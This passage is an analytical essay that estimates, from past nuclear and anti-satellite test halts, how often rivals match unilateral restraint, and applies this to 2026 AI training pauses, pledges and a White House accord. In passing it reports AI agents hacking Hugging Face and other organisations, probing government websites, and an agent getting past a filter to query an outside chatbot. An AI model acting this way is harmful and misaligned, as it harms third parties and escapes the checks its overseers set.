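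They also count neutron bombs as a successful case of restraint. They define success as restraint in development, quantity, deployment or use, and the United States did not deploy the weapon in Europe. But it made components from 1978, and Reagan ordered production in 1981. Reclassifying both cases as failures has little effect on the overall success rate, which falls from 59% to 54% (22 of 41).

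Many of the successes concern weapons that were not particularly effective, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge. The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often states give up something they badly want.

### Every declared halt to tests

A narrower reference class can come closer to including every case. Halts to nuclear and anti-satellite tests are good candidates because governments usually announce them, which gives each halt a starting date, and because others can often detect when testing resumes.

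The class covers unilateral halts to nuclear testing declared since 1958. It leaves out offers that governments never carried out, such as Eisenhower's conditional proposal in August 1957 to suspend tests for up to two years. It also leaves out the 1976 Soviet-American promise not to test above 150 kilotons while a treaty awaited ratification, because the two sides had agreed on it. India's gap in testing between 1974 and 1998 is excluded because it had no announced beginning.

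The three-power halt of 1958 qualifies even though the powers were negotiating, because none of them had agreed to stop. A United Nations background paper also calls it a "unilateral voluntary moratorium". The United States and Britain began their halts together, so the two count as one case.

| Announced | Who stopped what | Could the main rival still match it? | Rival after one year | Rival after five years | Did the actor resume within five years? |
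|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | Soviet Union, nuclear tests | Yes | Ignored | Ignored | Yes |
| October 1958 | United States and Britain, nuclear tests | Yes | Matched | Reversed | Yes |
| November 1958 | Soviet Union, nuclear tests | No, this was a reply | – | – | Yes |
| June 1963 | United States, atmospheric nuclear tests | Yes | Matched | Matched | No |
| 1983 | Soviet Union, anti-satellite weapons | Yes | Ignored | Matched | No |
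| July 1985 | Soviet Union, nuclear tests | Yes | Ignored | Ignored | Yes |
| October 1991 | Soviet Union, nuclear tests | Yes | Matched | Matched | No |
| April 1992 | France, nuclear tests | No, Russia had stopped | – | – | Yes |
| October 1992 | United States, nuclear tests | No, this was a reply | – | – | No |
| January 1996 | France, nuclear tests | No, Russia had stopped | – | – | No |
| July 1996 | China, nuclear tests | No, its rivals had stopped | – | – | No |
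| 2022 | United States, destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Yes | Unknown | Due in 2027 | Due in 2027 |

The list is probably incomplete. India and Pakistan reportedly declared halts after their 1998 tests, and North Korea declared one in 2018. Adding any of these to the table would require checking its terms and how the rival responded.

The last case is unknown for a different reason. Scharre and Lamberth report that the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and wanted this to become an international norm, but their study appeared in the same year as the promise. Coding the response therefore requires later evidence about Russia and China. Promises from American allies would not settle it.

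Even well-documented halts have disputed dates. The Russian foreign ministry dates its present moratorium to 1990, according to Noticias Latam's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), while the Acronym Institute dates it to October 1991. The Soviet Union last tested on 24 October 1990, and Gorbachev announced a halt on 5 October 1991. Under the inclusion rule, the case begins with the announcement. Medalia's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (2003), a chronology for the American Congress, dates the American law restricting tests to 2 October 1992. The United States therefore matched the halt three days before the one-year mark. A coder who started the case in October 1990 would have to record the halt as "ignored" at one year, because the United States tested seven times in 1991.

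### How often a rival matched a halt

In seven of the twelve halts, the main rival could still respond by stopping too. The result is known for six of these. The rival was holding back in three of the six after one year and in three after five years, but not the same three, because by then the Soviet Union had broken the three-power moratorium and Congress had answered the Soviet anti-satellite halt that the White House had ignored.

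Dividing three by six gives 50%, but that method works badly for small numbers. If a rival had matched two halts out of two, it would give a rate of 100%. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely at the start. After *s* matched halts out of *n*:

estimated rate = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

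Three out of six gives 4 ÷ 8, which is still 50%. The same assumption also gives a probability curve over all possible rates. This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1, so its height at a rate *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *s*</sup>. For three out of six, the middle 95% of the curve runs from 18% to 82%.

That range is wide, and reasonable changes to the coding also move the centre.

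| How the class is counted | Matched | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five years | 3 of 6 | 50% | 18–82% |
| Matched at any time in five years | 4 of 6 | 63% | 29–90% |
| After five years, with 1983 as unmatched because only Congress responded | 2 of 6 | 38% | 10–71% |
| The same, with 1963 also unmatched because Moscow may have wanted the treaty anyway | 1 of 6 | 25% | 4–58% |
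| After one year, if rivals matched the 2022 halt | 4 of 7 | 56% | 24–84% |
| After one year, if they ignored it | 3 of 7 | 44% | 16–76% |
| After five years, halts since 1980 only | 2 of 3 | 60% | 19–93% |
| After five years, only halts that outsiders could check fairly easily (1963 and 1983) | 2 of 2 | 75% | 29–99% |
| After five years, if all three missing halts qualified and rivals matched them | 6 of 9 | 64% | 35–88% |
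| The same, if rivals matched none of them | 3 of 9 | 36% | 12–65% |

Rivals matched a halt in three of the six known cases. That result would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 10% or above 90%, so the class counts against claims that rivals never respond or nearly always do. It does not show whether rivals usually match a halt.

The figure for checkable halts looks encouraging, but it comes from only two cases. Those halts were also narrower than the others, since the United States could still test underground after 1963 and the Soviet halt of 1983 did not cover nuclear weapons. They may have succeeded as much because they were narrow as because they were easy to check.

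"Recent" cases are also hard to find. Since 1992, the only halt in the table that a main rival could still match is the American anti-satellite pledge, and its result is unknown. With no known cases, the rule of succession gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 50%, with every rate equally likely. The estimate alone does not show whether it is based on six known cases or none, so the range has to be reported with it.

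The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges because the formula assumes that the cases are independent and share one underlying rate. The cases are not all independent, since Khrushchev's broken moratorium made American officials less willing to trust the Soviet halt of 1985.

The reference class problem also appears within this small class. Suppose an American official in July 1985 wanted to estimate the chance that a rival would match a test halt within a year. The official would have known of four earlier halts, two American and two Soviet. Rivals had matched both American halts but neither Soviet one. The estimate would be 50% based on all four halts, 0% based on the Soviet ones and 100% based on the American ones.

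### Whether the halts lasted and whether rivals believed them

All the halts in the table bear on whether restraint can hold, including those that no rival could still match. Eleven of them began at least five years ago, and in six of those the actor had not resumed after five years. Using the rule of succession, the estimated rate at which halts last five years is 54%, with a range of 28% to 79%.

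The dates of the halts matter more than the average. Four of the six halts before 1990 ended within five years, but only one of the five after it did. The end of the Cold War is an obvious explanation. The negotiations on a full test ban, which began in 1994, gave governments another reason to continue their halts.

The only reversal after 1990 was by France. According to Medalia, President François Mitterrand said in January 1993 that France would refrain from testing as long as the United States and Russia did. As in Germany after Bismarck, a change of leader undid the assurance. The new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight tests in June 1995, while the United States and Russia were still refraining. France carried out six and announced a final end to its testing in January 1996.

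In July 1993 President Bill Clinton said he planned to continue the American halt to nuclear testing through September 1994 as long as no other nation tested. China tested that October, but Clinton extended the halt the following March. China tested seven times between October 1993 and July 1996, then began its own moratorium. Seven weeks before that, it had said it needed only one more test, which fits the pattern that states tend to stop when they have little left to gain.

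There is much less evidence on whether rivals believed the halts. Of the seven halts that rivals could still match, they clearly disbelieved three: both openings of 1958 and the Soviet halt of 1985. The other four should be recorded as "unknown". These cases cannot be used to estimate how often rivals believed a halt, because governments usually scoff at a rival's announcement in public but may leave no record of quietly believing it. The cases do show that a rival could match a halt without believing it, since the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 despite having dismissed the American offer.

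### Where the test halts stand in 2026

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and Russia has not tested one since the Soviet test of October 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. China and France last tested in 1996. These moratoria remain voluntary because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. By the summer of 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

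On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he intended to resume American nuclear testing, to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret (Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026)). Both countries deny it. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia still respected its moratorium but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a real test. Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reported on 15 November that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, had repeated the warning in an interview. Ulyanov urged nuclear states to keep their moratoria and thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

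No resumption by the United States or Russia had come to light by mid-November 2026. The 1991 halt therefore still counts as matched after 35 years, but Trump's accusation means it now also counts as disbelieved.

American suspicion of secret Russian tests predates Trump. Medalia lists press reports of possible tests from 1996, 1997 and 2001. In 1997 the American government reportedly dropped a claim about one event after less than three months, and in 2001 intelligence experts remained divided. A very small underground explosion is hard to detect, so "matched" here means that nobody has shown a breach.

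Both countries also continued weapons research after they halted nuclear test explosions. Between July 1997 and September 2003 the United States carried out 20 subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia announced seven in under four months in 1999 and 2000.

The rule of succession can also estimate the chance that testing will resume. The United States went 34 years without a test after October 1992, which gives a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (34 + 2), or about 3%, for the following year. That is a reasonable starting point, but it ignores a president's announcement that he intends to test. Kahneman and Tversky's approach would adjust the figure upwards by an amount that depends on how often such announcements lead to tests. France tested within three months of Chirac's announcement. Eisenhower declared in December 1959 that he was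 free to resume testing but never did, though his statement was weaker than the other two.

### Whether AI is too different from weapons

Someone could accept these figures for nuclear tests and still think them irrelevant to AI. Scharre and Lamberth give the most detailed account of the differences:

- AI has a vast range of civilian uses. They compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century.
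- Many companies and states can develop it, so more of them would have to cooperate. The test halts mostly depended on two or three governments.
- Nobody knows how valuable its military uses will be. States may resist giving up something that might decide a war, although they may also find it easier to give up a weapon on which their forces do not yet depend.
- Software is hard to inspect. A missile guided by AI can look the same as an ordinary one, and a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors had left.

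States did restrict particular products of industrial technology, such as exploding bullets. They failed to restrain submarines and bombers because of how navies and air forces used them in war, not because a submarine was hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest limiting specific uses of AI, or things that outsiders can observe, such as a drone's size, a ship's behaviour or the supply of advanced chips.

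Most of these differences make a matched halt less likely for AI than for nuclear tests. They are reasons to lower the rate, but a forecaster needs a starting rate to adjust. Rejecting the class also removes the favourable evidence in it, including Kennedy's 1963 halt and the American response to Gorbachev in 1991.

A pause in training large AI models also resembles a test halt in that the actor stops a repeated activity but keeps its staff and equipment, so it can resume. Research can continue during the halt, as it did in the American and Russian weapons laboratories. These similarities make test halts a closer comparison than the destruction of a stockpile, which is harder to undo. The comparison is weaker on verification, because seismographs can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, whereas monitoring AI training would probably require tracking chips or access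 to data centres.

A forecaster can allow for these doubts by giving each historical case less weight. If a test halt counts half as much as a real AI case, three matches out of six become 1.5 out of three. The estimate stays at 50%, but the range widens from 18–82% to 12–88%. If each counts a tenth as much, the range is about 5% to 95%, and the class provides almost no information.

The same conditions should apply to any other class, such as scientific moratoria or voluntary corporate pledges. A class of scientific moratoria would have to include every one that scientists announced, even those their colleagues ignored, and leave out any that no competitor could have matched. Asilomar might well qualify, but the success rate would depend on how many less famous moratoria also did.

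## The AI pauses and pledges of 2026 judged by that class

A case belongs to the class of test halts if the actor could have gone ahead and its rival could both see the restraint and match it. In 2026 American AI companies stopped some of their training, promised to let outside evaluators in, signed an accord at the White House and postponed work on a new model. Only some of these acts meet the conditions. The companies also have two kinds of rival, each other and China, and the two may interpret the same act differently.

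### What the companies did

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause AI development on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and it had previously committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Under version 3.0, Anthropic kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons but would pause only if it judged that it was leading the AI race and that the risk was material. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

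Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways a company can hold back alone. It can burn a lead, slowing down only as far as its advantage allows, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. After February, Anthropic promised only to burn a lead.

In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its own models had hacked outside organisations. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several pauses followed:

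- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week stop to part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced this to an agent that had got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

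*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that both companies largely restarted after the July incidents once they had strengthened their safeguards, and that neither had begun a formal pause to slow the field. The think tank wants the two governments to discuss a slower pace.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*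 (Berkowitz, 2026), and OpenAI pledged to admit evaluators too.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duties and that Trump called it "morally binding".

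On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research runs would continue and that Anthropic might extend the delay. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, but they did not respond with a delay of their own.

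| Episode | Does it enter the class? | Labels by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its pause promise, February | No, because nobody stopped or resumed anything | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, August | Yes, with a mixed motive | Reversed within weeks; matching unknown |
| OpenAI pauses its top models, September | Yes, with a mixed motive | Unknown |
| Anthropic offers access to evaluators, September | No, because it promised access and not a halt | OpenAI made the same pledge; Beijing disbelieved the wider call |
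| White House accord, September | No, because companies may train as fast as before | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Yes | Unknown; one-year check due in November 2027 |

The February change most resembles Eisenhower's statement in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, although it did not do so under him. The evaluator pledge resembles Reagan's invitation to Soviet experts to measure an American nuclear test in Nevada, which offered openness instead of a halt to testing.

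### Stopping after an incident

After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a company has reasons to stop that are unrelated to slowing the field. It needs to find the fault, and it may face legal action. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI could have gone ahead, but only at considerable risk to itself.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is sincere, meaning that it will keep holding back whenever safety requires it. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of others would pause after a serious attack, seeing a company do so raises the observer's estimate to only 33%. If 30% of sincere companies and 10% of others would delay their main model without any incident, seeing that delay raises the estimate from 30% to 56%. The delay is less common than the pause, but it raises the estimate more because sincere companies are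 three times as likely as others to do it.

Amodei stressed that no safety incident had caused the November delay, so on this reasoning it is the more informative act. But there are other possible explanations. Anthropic was moving sensitive training onto isolated computers to protect its models from theft, which a company with no interest in pacing might also do. It also announced the delay eleven days after raising $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Announcing it before the sale might have lowered the share price, so Anthropic risked less money by announcing it afterwards.

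The two pauses in August show how easily someone coding these cases could record a match where there is none. Two competitors held back in the same month, but each was dealing with its own incident, so the shared timing does not make the pauses cooperation.

Doubts about motive extended beyond the pauses to Amodei's call. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an EconoTimes article from The Conversation, asked whether the call was a safety measure or a strategic retreat. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some people took it for marketing before the share sale, while others thought pacing did not go nearly far enough.

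### How Washington read the calls

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 14 September Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Trump was accusing advocates of a slowdown of bad faith, while Bessent was predicting what China would do and left open that Chinese cooperation might change his answer.

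*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, makes the historical argument. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and concludes that "Unilateral disarmament does not work". That count is weak evidence without an estimate of how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty. The piece itself attributes the restraint of most allies to American protection, which is evidence that states hold back when they have a reason to.

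Carlsmith thinks a prediction like Bessent's can be self-fulfilling. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, it can then be best for you to hold back too.

How confident you need to be that the rival will hold back depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose a surviving world led by your own country is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that if neither side rushes, the result is a world midway between the two countries' preferences, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. If a world led by the rival is worth 50, holding back is better as long as the rival's chance of rushing is below 54%. If it is worth 20, that chance must be below 16%.

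These values are invented, but they show why Amodei's essay sent Washington a mixed message. He asked for a slower pace but also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". An official who accepts the warning needs far more proof of Chinese restraint before agreeing to slow down.

The administration signed the accord, and in September the White House agreed with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither step limits how fast anyone trains models. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

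### How Beijing read them

Amodei's September essay also urged the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands and to act against smugglers, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese official responses focused on this request. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026) reported the newspaper's claim that the true aim was to curb Chinese AI. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. None of these statements offered a slowdown in return.

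Alberto credits the "Cold War playbook" line to Xi Jinping, but it came from the editorial. This matters for coding because a state newspaper shows what the government wants readers to think, which may differ from what Xi believes. In a speech at the launch of the Beijing-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and showed some openness to international cooperation.

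Chinese suspicion of Anthropic predates the essay. Around the start of September, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV attacked the company and set two conditions for talks with Washington. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", including through third-party audits. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have made a related criticism, describing Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models as the core of a protective framing around its close ties to the American military. A reader who sees the company that way will take its restraint as part of American policy.

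The CCTV post is useful because it named evidence that might change Beijing's mind, which Dulles never did for Moscow. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already mostly met the second condition, and the accord later added external auditors. But the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. A Chinese official could reasonably say that the condition remains unmet. The official Chinese statements on the essay predate the accord, so they don't show how Beijing judged it.

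The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for how China interpreted the call for a slower pace, which came with a request for chip controls. Moscow thought the plan would make American dominance permanent, and Beijing thought the same of the call. Amodei told Americans that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. That makes the proposal easier for Americans to accept, but it gives other countries less reason to trust the offer, because a country that would keep its lead anyway gives up little by agreeing.

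### What an outsider could check

Other governments would probably have detected a large nuclear explosion, so the absence of any detection was evidence that a test halt was holding. Outsiders cannot check a training pause this way, because they would not detect a model being trained. They learned of the 2026 pauses from the companies' own announcements, and could not even be sure what had caused OpenAI's September pause.

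Hugging Face disclosed the July hacking attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. Outsiders can sometimes catch an AI system that does harm, but a company that quietly resumed training would leave no victim to report it. In this respect, a training pause is closer to the Soviet promise on biological weapons than to a test halt.

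Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this. Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November he reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

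Even with full access to Anthropic, an evaluator could see whether Anthropic is training a large model, but not whether a laboratory that admits no evaluators is doing so. METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, is American, and Beijing may not trust its findings. Under the 1963 treaty, by contrast, each government could rely on its own instruments.

The six points of the checklist come out as follows for the three acts that tell an observer most:

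| What to record | Training pauses, August and September | Evaluator pledge | Pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the actor | A few weeks of some training at first; later, all training of OpenAI's top models | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | At least six weeks on the main model, partly offset by smaller research |
| Ease of copying | Easy, since any company would need to fix the fault | Fairly easy, since access can be narrower than promised | Harder, but it also served security needs |
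| Visibility | Company statements | Evaluators can report on one company at a time | Company statement, perhaps confirmed by evaluators |
| Reversibility | Companies restarted within weeks | A company can withdraw access | Anthropic plans to resume in January |
| Rival's prior belief | Beijing's distrust of American companies predates September | Low in Beijing: the CCTV post attacked Anthropic beforehand | Low in Beijing for the same reason |
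| Conflicting evidence | OpenAI's second incident came weeks after it restarted | Request for chip controls; weaker pause promise in February | Weaker pause promise in February; Amodei's rejection of a full pause |

The last entry depends partly on interpretation. In the November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei has not explained whether he would want a full pause if every relevant country joined. Without that answer, rivals cannot tell what Anthropic would do in return for their restraint.

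### Where the comparison with test halts breaks down

Like the American halt to nuclear testing in 1958, Anthropic's delay has a fixed term and can be extended. Khrushchev dismissed the 1958 halt because preparing new tests took a year anyway. A competitor could similarly dismiss Anthropic's six weeks, during which the company is repairing its security and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work.

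The class suggests a roughly 50% chance that a rival will match a halt, with a very wide range. For AI, the number of rivals also matters. If each of the three other large American laboratories had a 50% chance of matching Anthropic's delay, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would match it would be 12.5%. Adding two Chinese laboratories would lower it to about 3%.

However, companies do not decide independently, and the endorsements of 12 September came within hours. Amodei explains such copying by recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. That could work for evaluators, because a competitor gives up little by using them. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a competitor gains customers by not copying it.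 In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. By November Amodei was asking for a federal law, including speed limits, because he doubted voluntary measures would ensure wide compliance.

AI's general-purpose use adds a problem that the nuclear powers mostly did not have. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI is poorly suited to treaties on things that states can define and count, since its main effects may come through the systems it changes. They cite Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that restraint becomes harder when military and civilian users both depend on a technology and outsiders cannot tell the two uses apart. A company that stops training can also go on selling its existing models, including to the armed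 forces, so a rival government still sees a growing business that works with the military.

AI pauses are also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing its pause in August, which gave competitors little time to match the pause. A coder who checked only after one year and five years would miss the episode. An AI class needs earlier checks, perhaps at one month and three months, chosen before anyone knows the results. On that schedule, a coder would first check Anthropic's delay on 30 December 2026, before its planned end. The second check would come at the end of February 2027, when outsiders may know whether the company resumed in January and whether any competitor waited with it.
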